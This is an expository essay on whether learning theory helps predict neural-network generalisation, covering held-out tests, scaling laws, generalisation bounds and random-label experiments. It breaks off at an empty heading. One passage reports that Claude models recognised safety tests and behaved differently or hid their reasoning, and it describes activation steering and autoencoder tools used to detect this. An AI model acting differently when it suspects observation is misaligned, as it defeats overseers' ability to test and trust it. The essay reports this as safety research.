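# Whether Theory Improves Predictions of How Neural Networks Generalise

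## What generalisation is and what can be measured

In machine learning, generalisation is how a trained neural network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Neural networks underlie current image classifiers and language models, and nobody can test one on every input it will meet in use. Relying on a network therefore means predicting its behaviour, even if only by assuming that it will keep working about as well as it has so far. Researchers can base these predictions on the many measurements that can be made of a network, and they can add a mathematical theory of how networks learn. How much the theory adds is disputed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a useful theory is on its way, but concedes that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

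### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where θ stands for adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly a unit in one layer affects the units in the next. The input passes through the layers in turn, and the intermediate values are called activations. The arrangement of layers, called the architecture, defines a family of functions, and each setting of θ gives one function in that family.

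Training is the search for a good setting. The developer assembles a training set of inputs with their correct outputs and chooses a loss, a number that is low when the network's outputs are close to the correct ones and high when they are not. (For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is whatever comes next in it.) Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

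θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the step size. In the usual version, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses only a small batch of the training data. The starting parameters are random, and the order of the data usually is too, so two runs of the same program with different random seeds end with different parameters θ.

### The generalisation gap

A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 as a test set. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the training images and 8% of the test images. Its generalisation gap is the difference, 7 percentage points.

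Strictly, the gap is the difference between the network's training error and its error over the whole population of such images, which nobody can observe and the test set only estimates. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, write the relation as R[f] = R_S[f] + Δ(f), where R[f] is the error of the predictor f over the population, R_S[f] is its error on the training sample S, and Δ(f) is the gap. This is true by definition, but it is useful because training can often reduce R_S[f] to zero, and the population error then equals the gap. In one of their examples, a network with about 1.6 million parameters classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and between 86% and 89% of the test images, depending on which standard precautions against overfitting were used, so the gap was 11 to 14 percentage points.

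A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. A program that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time on both training and new images, so its gap is zero. A lookup table of the training images makes no errors on them but cannot classify new ones. Hardt and Recht's network had more than thirty parameters for every training image, enough to memorise them all, and networks of this sort can fit randomly assigned labels. A theory of generalisation has to explain why, when trained on real labels, the network did much better on new images than a lookup table would.

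### Three things people want to predict

Someone who asks how a network will generalise may want to know its average error on more data of the same kind, its error on a different kind of data, or how it will behave where the training data are consistent with more than one behaviour. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be almost useless for another.

Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who learns to judge mangoes by colour and softness after tasting some. Statistical theory assumes that the mangoes already tasted and those still on the stall are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If so, the shopper's record on a fresh sample of mangoes is direct evidence of how well they will judge the next one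 they buy. If the stallholder switches to a variety that stays green when ripe, the assumption fails and the new mangoes are out-of-distribution.

The medical imaging study *NeuroPlast* reports that a skin-cancer classifier trained on images collected in Vienna was right on 81.7% of images within that collection but 65.2% of images from Barcelona. Its detection rate for melanoma, already poor at 45.2%, fell to 18.6%. A chest X-ray classifier in the same study dropped from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from other countries. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonia cases there but raised a false alarm on about four in ten of the normal images, a difference that average accuracy does not show.

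Researchers can easily cross from one kind of data to the other by accident. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They traced most of the drop to slightly harder images, and could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The drops were regular enough that one could hope to predict them. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the CIFAR-10 results well, with new accuracy equal to about 1.69 times the old accuracy, minus 72.7 points.

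When the training data leave a behaviour open, the same training procedure can produce different results from one run to the next. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports this in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Networks with equal scores on in-distribution data diverged on specially designed tests, even when they differed only in random seed. The paper contrasts this with a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected were cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so any network with the lowest possible in-distribution error would have to use it and would share the defect. Whether a language model will turn out misaligned after further training on a narrow task is also a question about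 behaviour that the training data leave open.

### Two rules that fit the same data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a case small enough to follow completely. A network must label strings of round brackets true or false. One possible rule is equal count, under which a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Another is nesting, which also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left. Both rules label `(()())` true and `))` false. They disagree on `))((`, which is true under equal count but false under nesting.

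The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, only on strings where the two rules agree. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on further strings of that kind. The researchers then tested the networks on strings where the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks, or 24%, always followed the equal-count rule. Twenty-eight followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Eighteen judged each string by its first bracket, a rule they had not followed on the training data, where it would have failed badly. The others fell in between. A researcher could not have told these groups apart by their accuracy on the familiar strings.

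Experiments on English grammar give a similar result. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The statement "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" is ambiguous because the network can produce the correct question, "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question. Runs from all 50 random seeds scored 100% on the ambiguous sentences. On the unambiguous ones, the runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, while the scores of other runs kept swinging back and forth during training.

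A counting argument shows that more training data of the same kind would not remove the difficulty. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses the example of functions that turn a whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Suppose the training data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits these observations and sends 0 to 0. The function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits them but sends 0 to 9. Altogether 19^16 functions fit, some 288 quintillion, and they split evenly over the 19 possible outputs for 0. In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any chosen output at any chosen unseen input. Each further observation reduces the number of functions that fit, but those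 that remain are still split evenly over the possible outputs at every unseen input.

Two natural reasons to prefer f(x) = x are that it is simpler and that such rules have worked in the past. Ebtekar and colleagues answer the appeal to experience by applying the same counting argument to whole learning problems instead of single inputs, since past problems do not logically constrain the next one either. They accept simplicity as a guide, in a version that favours programs that are short given the information already available. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more doubtful about appeals to simplicity in general. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model with good generalisation, and they point out that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. Neither position refutes the counting result, which establishes that a prediction about untried inputs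 needs some premise besides the training data. The result has limited implications for real tasks, because it weighs every conceivable function equally, including the vast majority that look like noise, and nobody supposes that real tasks arise in that way.

### Inductive bias

Many functions fit the training data equally well, and a trained network arrives at one of them. Inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these functions rather than others. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes this bias to the architecture, the optimiser (the particular variant of gradient descent), the scale of the starting weights and the rule for when to stop training.

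Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) illustrate the bias in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* by fitting a curve to noisy points. The curve is a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that get wigglier as their degree rises. There are more polynomials than points, so infinitely many weighted sums pass through every point. Gradient descent started at zero reaches the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. In the standard scaling, a high-degree polynomial needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect, so gradient descent fits what it can with smooth, low-degree polynomials and uses the wiggly ones sparingly, to fit the remaining noise. Rescaling the polynomials changes this preference, even though the data and the available curves stay the same.

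In networks, the sources of the bias are harder to separate. Li and colleagues' single-layer transformers never learned nesting, while their two-layer transformers tended towards it. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, favoured nesting in two-layer networks and equal count in networks with one or three layers. Changing only the random seed could shift a network's score on the disputed strings by more than 90 points. So the principle that weight decay favours simple rules would have predicted these results poorly, unless one already knew which rule was simple for which network.

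The composition of the training data also affects which rule networks learn, even when the data is consistent with both. Qin and colleagues gave their networks a side task of copying statements word for word, which is compatible with any rule for forming questions. When the statements to be copied contained a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the networks learned the main-clause rule for questions in most runs. Without such statements, they learned it in none of the 50 runs.

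### What researchers can measure

Almost everything about a network can be measured. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value in a training run, and compute any statistic from them. They see complexity as the obstacle, because the quantities are numerous and interact in nonlinear ways.

Researchers can measure the loss at every training step and for each example, which gives a curve over training as well as a final value. They can also compute the overall size of the weights, or how far the weights have moved from their starting point. Gradients show the direction in which an example would change the parameters, and whether two examples would change them in the same direction. Activations show what happens inside the network on a given input. In a transformer, they include the attention pattern, which records how heavily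 the network draws on each earlier symbol. The data also have measurable properties, such as the number of distinct sentence structures or the way input features vary together.

Repeated training runs provide further evidence, though they are expensive for large models. Li and colleagues could have learned almost nothing about how widely outcomes vary from a single bracket network. Qin and colleagues also measured variation within a run, by saving the network every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in its out-of-distribution accuracy from one save to the next.

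### What a held-out test can and cannot show

The most direct way to measure generalisation is a held-out test, which counts errors on labelled examples kept out of training. It requires no theory of neural networks, because for a fixed classifier and a fresh random sample, the proportion of errors is an unbiased estimate of the error over the whole population, however the network works. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning shows in *Generalization in Classification* that with n test examples, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most √(0.25/n). About 10,000 examples are therefore enough to estimate the true error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, or about 15,000 by a stricter calculation that avoids large-sample approximations. Any theory meant to predict average in-distribution error competes with this easy and reliable method.

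The guarantee fails if the test examples are not independent of the training examples. In *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, the training and test sets contained photographs of the same patients. When the researchers divided the data by patient instead, mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system ranks cases of each disease, fell from 0.976 to 0.642.

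Repeated use of one test set can also make results misleading, because developers who keep whatever scores best are in effect fitting to the test. In practice the damage may be modest. Recht and colleagues checked for it by collecting new images for two of the most heavily used test sets in the field. Later models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, lost less accuracy on the new ones than earlier models did. Sampling error on the 10,000 new ImageNet images was at most about one point, too little to explain the drops. Differences between the old and new images lowered accuracy far more than reuse did.

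Even a flawless held-out test measures only average performance on the distribution it samples. For the bracket networks, a larger sample of strings on which both rules agree would have measured the same near-perfect accuracy more precisely, but would not have shown whether the networks had learned equal count or nesting. Strings like ))(( can show this, but the researchers had to know both rules to choose them. Nobody has a full list of the rules that fit a large language model's training data, or of the inputs on which those rules disagree. A held-out test also requires a trained network, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that it shows only after the fact whether a classifier has generalised, without giving any reason to have expected that it would.

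## The argument that theory gets more out of measurements

Even a held-out test supports a prediction about future inputs only if they will come from the same source as the test examples, which the developer has to know or suppose on other grounds. A premise of this sort, connecting a measured quantity to the outcome someone wants to predict, is a linking assumption. The one behind a held-out test is simple and often reasonable. For other measurements, such as the size of the weights or a pattern of activations, it is much less clear what the linking assumption should be, and some researchers think that theory can provide it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion, although most of them defend only part of it at a time:

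1. A measurement of a network supports a prediction about untested inputs only together with a linking assumption.
2. Theory supplies linking assumptions and gives reasons to believe them, by deriving them from facts about the data, the architecture and the training method.
3. Theory also leads researchers to measure quantities that they would otherwise have ignored.
4. People who have a good theory should therefore make better predictions than people who have the same network and the same budget but no theory.

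Ebtekar and colleagues use a counting argument to show that the training data alone leave every answer possible on an unseen input, so it is hard to dispute that some linking assumption is necessary. Theories differ in whether they supply good assumptions or good ideas about what to measure.

### Two losses and three forecasts

Suppose a developer has trained language models with N and 10N parameters, measured test losses of 4.0 and 3.2, and wants to predict the loss at 100N before paying to train a model of that size. If the loss falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it will be 2.40. If it falls by the same proportion each time, which makes it a power law, it will be 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56. But text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and only the loss above this floor can shrink. If the floor is 2.0, the part above it fell from 2.0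 to 1.2, a factor of 0.6. If that part shrinks by the same factor again, it will be 0.72 at 100N, for a total loss of 2.72.

| Assumption | Loss after k tenfold increases | 100N | 1,000N | 100,000N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in log size | 4.0 − 0.8k | 2.40 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Pure power law | 4.0 × 0.8^k | 2.56 | 2.05 | 1.31 |
| Power law with a floor of 2.0 | 2.0 + 2.0 × 0.6^k | 2.72 | 2.43 | 2.16 |

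All three formulas fit both measurements exactly. Their forecasts for 100N differ by up to 0.32, which is 40% of the improvement from the first model to the second, and measuring the two losses more precisely would not make the forecasts agree. A little theory shows that the straight line must eventually fail, because the usual loss for language models cannot be negative and the line reaches zero at 100,000N, though it may still hold at 100N. Choosing between the two power laws requires knowing the floor. A theorist who could derive the power law and its floor from the statistics of text could make a definite forecast from the same two measurements.

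The developer may be able to manage without the theorist. If she trains three models, each ten times as large as the last, and measures losses L₁, L₂ and L₃, she can solve for the floor:

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

With losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.72, this gives a floor of 2.0. The estimate is sensitive to noise, since a third loss of 2.70 would lower it to 1.87 and one of 2.74 would raise it to 2.12. More small models would make it more stable. She would still be assuming that the loss follows a power law with a constant floor, but she could have taken that assumption from other people's experiments.

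Researchers found deep learning's scaling laws in roughly this way, by fitting curves, and the laws now supply the linking assumption for one of the field's most useful forecasting methods. Simon and colleagues describe them as empirical regularities in which, within a family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law in the network's size, the amount of data and the computing budget. Nobody yet knows why, and no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks in advance. Simon and colleagues regard predicting them from first principles as a decisive test for any explanation of the laws.

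### Choosing what to measure

Simon and colleagues warn that most statistics of a network obey no simple law, or seem to obey none until someone plots them against the right quantity. They also review a case in which an elementary calculation supplied that quantity. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the loss along one direction is roughly ½aθ², where θ is the distance from the bottom and a is the curvature. The gradient is then aθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes the network from θ to (1 − ηa)θ. If a is between zero and 2/η, the distance shrinks at every step. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and ends higher up the other side. The calculation gives researchers a reason to compute the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and compare it with 2/η.

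In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others measured sharpness, a measure of the loss's curvature, in three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, using the full training set at every step. At every learning rate η they chose, the sharpness rose until it was at or just above 2/η and then hovered there. Someone who logged the sharpness without knowing the theory would have had little reason to compare it with 2/η. The simple calculation behind that number does not explain why training continued instead of diverging, which was explained by later work on how the curvature itself changes. More importantly for generalisation, the pattern concerns the training process. Simon and colleagues list the connection between curvature and generalisation as an open problem, so theory has successfully guided measurement here but has not so far had the same success in predicting behaviour on new inputs.

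Theory can also lead researchers to measure the wrong thing. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, the leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things was superposition, the hypothesis that a network that runs out of neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers who accepted it had good reason to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and to study that instead of the original. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its main evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing its size or training data, raised the share to between 99% and 100%. If he is right, a plausible theory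 led many people to build elaborate tools for a problem caused mostly by quirks of older networks.

### Steam engines and the sun

People who argue for theory often appeal to the history of physics. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares current AI to the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering long before they understood it. After a steam packet's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people, a House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Decades later, thermodynamics explained why hotter, higher-pressure engines were more efficient, and later theories of phase transitions helped explain when mechanical systems suddenly break. Hoogland compares AI guardrails to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests. He expects such measures to be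 insufficient in the end, because two models can behave identically on the training distribution and differently in use. He proposes using singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of the loss.

The history of the steam engine partly supports both sides. Simon and colleagues also use it, as an example of technology preceding science. The committee's recommendations did not depend on thermodynamics, and a sceptic could reasonably say that AI is at the stage where better materials and more inspection are the best investment. Hoogland's case would be stronger with an estimate of how many explosions the theory prevented that valves and inspections would not have.

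Simon and colleagues published the fullest recent case for optimism in April 2026. They expect a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would treat training roughly as mechanics treats motion. It would describe coarse statistics of a network instead of individual weights, and aim to predict typical behaviour accurately, whereas older learning theory mostly sought worst-case guarantees. They ask theorists to check every major development by experiment and to state where a theory stops working. They hope the theory will reduce trial and error in choosing training settings, provide ways to predict the effects of a dataset, and give safety work firmer foundations. In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, a podcast with Simon and Kunin, Kanjun Qiu described the prospect as less "guess and check" and more use of causal models to predict how a training run will turn out.

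LawrenceC, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) that learning mechanics had mostly served to produce more learning mechanics, with theorists explaining regularities that experimenters already knew. He allowed one notable exception, hyperparameter transfer, in which developers use trials on small networks to choose the training settings of a large one. Even there, he thought people could have found the rules by experiment or from a toy model. Deep learning engineers had told him that the academic theories were no use in their work on large language models. He also considered the project less ambitious than its title suggested, because it does not try to identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned.

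Three days later he took some of this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had associated theories of infinitely wide networks with a version in which, unlike in real networks, the weights hardly move during training and the network learns no new internal features. Another version, mean-field theory, scales the network's output differently, so that the weights move substantially and the network does learn such features. He had also credited hyperparameter transfer to one brilliant individual, Greg Yang, and now found that it grew out of several years of earlier research on how signals travel through wide random networks. He concluded that at least one theoretical tradition had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that held up in practice.

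LawrenceC's retraction is narrower than its title suggests. He came to accept that theory had improved predictions about training settings, but he still had doubts about predicting generalisation. He thought it far from established that any theory would explain why networks generalise, and he did not think the mean-field work addressed older puzzles such as the ability of networks to fit random labels. When a commenter remarked that hyperparameter transfer is only a matter of keeping activations at a stable size, he agreed that it has little direct bearing on safety.

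A comment by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob on another of LawrenceC's posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), helped to change LawrenceC's mind. Vaintrob asked readers to imagine people who feared that the sun might destroy the earth but had only the physics known before the Second World War. They would have had rough idealisations, an exact treatment of the hydrogen atom, some limiting cases, and the spectrum of sunlight, which carries limited information. To get further, they would have needed new instruments and new ways to interpret the output of old ones. Vaintrob hopes that current work on wide networks, toy problems and interpretability will play a similar part. He argued that until a theory reaches a critical mass, it will explain only tiny fractions of what people observe, so its failure to explain everything does not show that it is on the wrong track.

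LawrenceC replied that physicists in the 1930s knew much more about the sun than Vaintrob's account suggests. Spectral lines had revealed its composition. Physicists also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, and in the 1920s Arthur Eddington argued that the missing mass was the source of the sun's energy. Astronomers had found regular relationships between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars, and had theories of what some stars become when they die. In deep learning, LawrenceC saw scaling laws as the counterpart of the regular relationships, and infinite-width limits as a rough counterpart of the theories of dead stars. He saw only rudimentary counterparts to the knowledge of the sun's composition and energy source. Vaintrob accepted the historical corrections and said he had intended a cartoon version of the history.

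One of LawrenceC's examples fits Vaintrob's point about old instruments well. Astronomers had recorded stellar spectra for decades and had taken the many metal lines as a sign that stars had much the same composition as the earth. In her 1925 thesis, Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin overturned that conclusion using the same kind of spectra and a new linking assumption, a recent theory of how heat ionises gases. She calculated that hydrogen was by far the most common element in stars.

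LawrenceC also brought up a less encouraging precedent, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the sun's age. Kelvin estimated about 20 million years, when the fossil record already pointed to hundreds of millions. His reasoning was competent, but he knew nothing of nuclear energy and so assumed the wrong source for the sun's heat. LawrenceC doubted that more theorising could have corrected the figure without the discoveries of radioactivity, relativity or quantum mechanics. He wants much more research on theory, but he thinks an approach that promises to explain large parts of deep learning should either offer a new insight of that kind or overcome scepticism with interesting empirical results.

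Historical comparisons cannot settle much more than this, partly because it is hard to say what a theory contributed, even long afterwards. In the 2025 post *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, Vaintrob asked which parts of a mobile phone would not exist without the theory of relativity, and how biology would differ if Darwin's theory had come fifty years later. Though on the side of theory, he wrote that some theoretical projects he had looked at were little more than a way for scientists to get AI funding for their existing interests, and that even good theorists fell into "elegance traps", extending a successful programme long after it had stopped producing new ideas. He also saw people dismiss modest improvements to known techniques as too theoretical. *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)* (2026) raises a related difficulty, that theory seems to have guided practice in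 some cases and only organised what practitioners already knew in others.

### Doing without theory

Linking assumptions can come from experience. A researcher who has measured a quantity and the eventual outcome for many networks can fit a curve and apply it to the next network. For example, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to their CIFAR-10 results, which requires no theory of why the new images were harder. The line predicts that a model with 90% accuracy on the old test will have about 79% on the new one.

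A fitted curve has its own assumption, that the next case resembles those in the sample. A program that guesses at random would score 10% on both CIFAR-10 tests, but the fitted line gives it a new accuracy of −56%. The line works for the range of models that Recht and colleagues tested but is absurd well outside it, and the data from inside the range do not show where it starts to fail. A correct theory might show this. But a theory's assumptions may also fail in new conditions, and deriving it from first principles does not protect it if one of the principles is false, as Kelvin's case shows. Advocates of theory need examples in which a theory kept working where the fitted curve failed.

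A simpler objection is that theory is not needed to predict average in-distribution error, because a held-out test can easily measure it. Theory has more to offer before the network has been trained, when labels are expensive, when the failures of interest are too rare to appear in a test, or when the conditions of use will differ from those of the test.

Useful tools may also come before theory. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, and used it to suppress the model's recognition of the tests. They could then resume testing. In Nanda's view, years of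 work towards a near-complete understanding of networks had contributed nothing to this. His own team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little until it tried them on concrete tasks. The autoencoders were good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but much simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

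Nanda and seven colleagues set out the new policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), proposing to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by empirical feedback. They were criticising the attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks, not mathematical theory, but their standard applies equally well to theory. Someone with a theory should be able to name a task on which it does better than a simple method.

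Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of networks' mechanisms and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still aims to do basic research on generalisation, and Lindsey lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as one of safety work's current needs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also lists predicting behaviour in novel situations as one use of the field. The disagreement is largely about whether general theory is the quickest way to make such predictions.

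A tool from Anthropic shows how far researchers can get without theory. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. No theory guarantees that the descriptions are true, and the training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Using a description as evidence of what a model believes therefore requires another linking assumption, that the description is faithful. The researchers supported this assumption by checking their findings with independent methods.

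The best reply in defence of theory is that direct testing is becoming less reliable for some of the most important questions. According to Nanda, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but if it does, its behaviour in tests is no longer a fair sample of its behaviour in use, and more tests of the same kind will not help. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help either, since Lindsey notes that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Developers then need some other basis for predicting what the model will do. This strengthens the case for wanting a theory, but it does not show that anyone has one, and the methods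 that have helped so far, which Nanda and Fraser-Taliente et al. describe, use comparatively little theory.

Theory may also be useful for reasons other than prediction. The guarantee behind held-out tests is a theorem, and people rely on it whenever they trust a test score. Theory can also supply concepts or help to locate a problem. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* compared learning theory to the physiology of neurons, which limits how much of the brain's complexity could lie inside single cells. On this view, sophisticated theories of training have failed to explain language models, and that is a reason to look for the explanation in the data. LawrenceC answered that the experiments with random labels had already shown that a theory of generalisation must take the data into account, and that simple toy models had been more productive than the sophisticated mathematics. Either way, a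 theory could have benefits of this kind without improving any particular forecast, so they have to be argued for separately.

### Five questions about the evidence

A theory improves predictions only if it beats a baseline, which is the best prediction available from the same measurements without the theory. It is easy to choose a baseline that is too weak. If a theorist forecasts the loss at 100N, the proper comparison is with a curve carefully fitted to measurements of the same small models. Beating a guess, or a straight line that nobody would use, is little evidence that the theory helps.

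A theory can legitimately explain old results, but it deserves more credit for a number that researchers committed to before the experiment, or at least calculated without using the outcome. A power law with an adjustable floor will pass exactly through any three losses that fall by smaller and smaller amounts, so a good fit to known results may only reflect the formula's flexibility. LawrenceC makes essentially this point in complaining about theory that explains what experimenters already know.

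Advocates of theory claim that it gives a reason to expect a relationship to hold under different conditions, such as a new architecture, another dataset or a much larger network. Among networks like those in the sample, a fitted relationship may predict just as well as a theory, so the claimed advantage shows only in tests where the conditions change.

A prediction should take less work than measuring the outcome, counting any extra training runs, demanding calculations and the expert's time. A method that needs fifty trained networks to estimate the test error of one has little practical use if labelled test data are available, even if its estimates are excellent.

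Failing that, a prediction could still be valuable if it covers something nobody can measure directly, such as a network that does not exist yet, a failure that occurs once in a hundred million uses, or how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested. Such predictions would be the most valuable, but they are also the hardest to check. Confidence in them has to come from similar cases where someone could measure the outcome afterwards.

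## Complexity measures computed from trained networks

Forecasts of average in-distribution error are a good way to test whether a theory works, because they can be checked on held-out data. Statistical learning theory is decades older than deep learning and has inspired dozens of complexity measures. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network, often using its training data but never test data, that should be higher when the generalisation gap is larger.

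### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how large the gap can be. The simplest one concerns a learner who must choose from a fixed list of N functions. Any one function on the list is unlikely to do much better on n random training examples than on the whole population, for the same reason that a held-out test is reliable. But the learner chooses after seeing the examples, and may pick a function that did well on them by luck. The longer the list, the likelier this is. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error that the learner accepts, every function f on the list satisfies

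R[f] ≤ R_S[f] + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

As before, R[f] is the error over the population and R_S[f] is the error on the training sample, so the square root is an upper bound on the gap between them. This bound falls as the number of examples grows and rises with ln N, the measure of complexity here.

For neural networks, the bound is far too high to be useful. A network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, belongs to a list of about 2^53,000,000 functions. With 50,000 training examples, the square root is about 19, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate on new images is at most 1,900 percentage points above the training error. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The square root would be below 1 only if the network had fewer than about 4,500 parameters.

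More refined bounds replace ln N with quantities that might be smaller and that researchers can measure. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of functions can label in every possible way. It measures capacity, and for neural networks it grows with the number of parameters. Other bounds use norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, because small weights limit how sharply the output can change when the input changes. These bounds usually combine the norm with the margin, the amount by which the network's output for the correct class exceeds its highest output for any other class. If the weights are small and the margins large, many slightly different functions would give the same labels, so it matters less which of them training found.

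Flatness is a property of the loss around the trained weights. In a flat region one can shift the weights a long way before the training loss rises, so a rough description of them is enough, and a rough description picks from a shorter list. (The local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, is a more elaborate measure of the same general kind.)

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters learned all the random labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the real labels, the gap between its training and test accuracy was only 11 to 14 points, the same range as in Hardt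 and Recht's example. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on real ones. The networks even fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and their test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

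A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training settings and the number of examples must give the same ceiling for the real and the random labels, because all of these were the same in both cases. With random labels the gap was about 90 points, so the ceiling must be at least that high. That makes it useless for the real labels, where the gap was far smaller. The theorem can still be true, but nobody could use it to predict which of the two networks would generalise.

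Zhang and colleagues concluded that standard explanations based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability fail for this reason. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels, so it is close to its maximum for these networks. Uniform stability is a limit on how much replacing a single example can change the result of training, whatever the labels are.

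A natural reply is that training confines the network to a much simpler family of functions than its parameter count suggests. Sterkenburg and colleagues spell out why the experiment counts against this. A network confined to a simple family could not fit random labels, so its high true error would show up as high training error as well, and it did not. Weight decay and the other usual precautions against overfitting do not provide the missing restriction either. Inception lost only about three points of test accuracy without them, and with them the ImageNet network could still fit about 90% of the random labels. (One smaller network, AlexNet, did fail to fit random labels with weight decay switched on.)

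The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or the trained weights. A network that has memorised random labels may have larger weights or smaller margins than one trained on real labels, and a bound could use that difference. Theorists spent the next few years looking for such bounds.

### Bounds that use the trained weights

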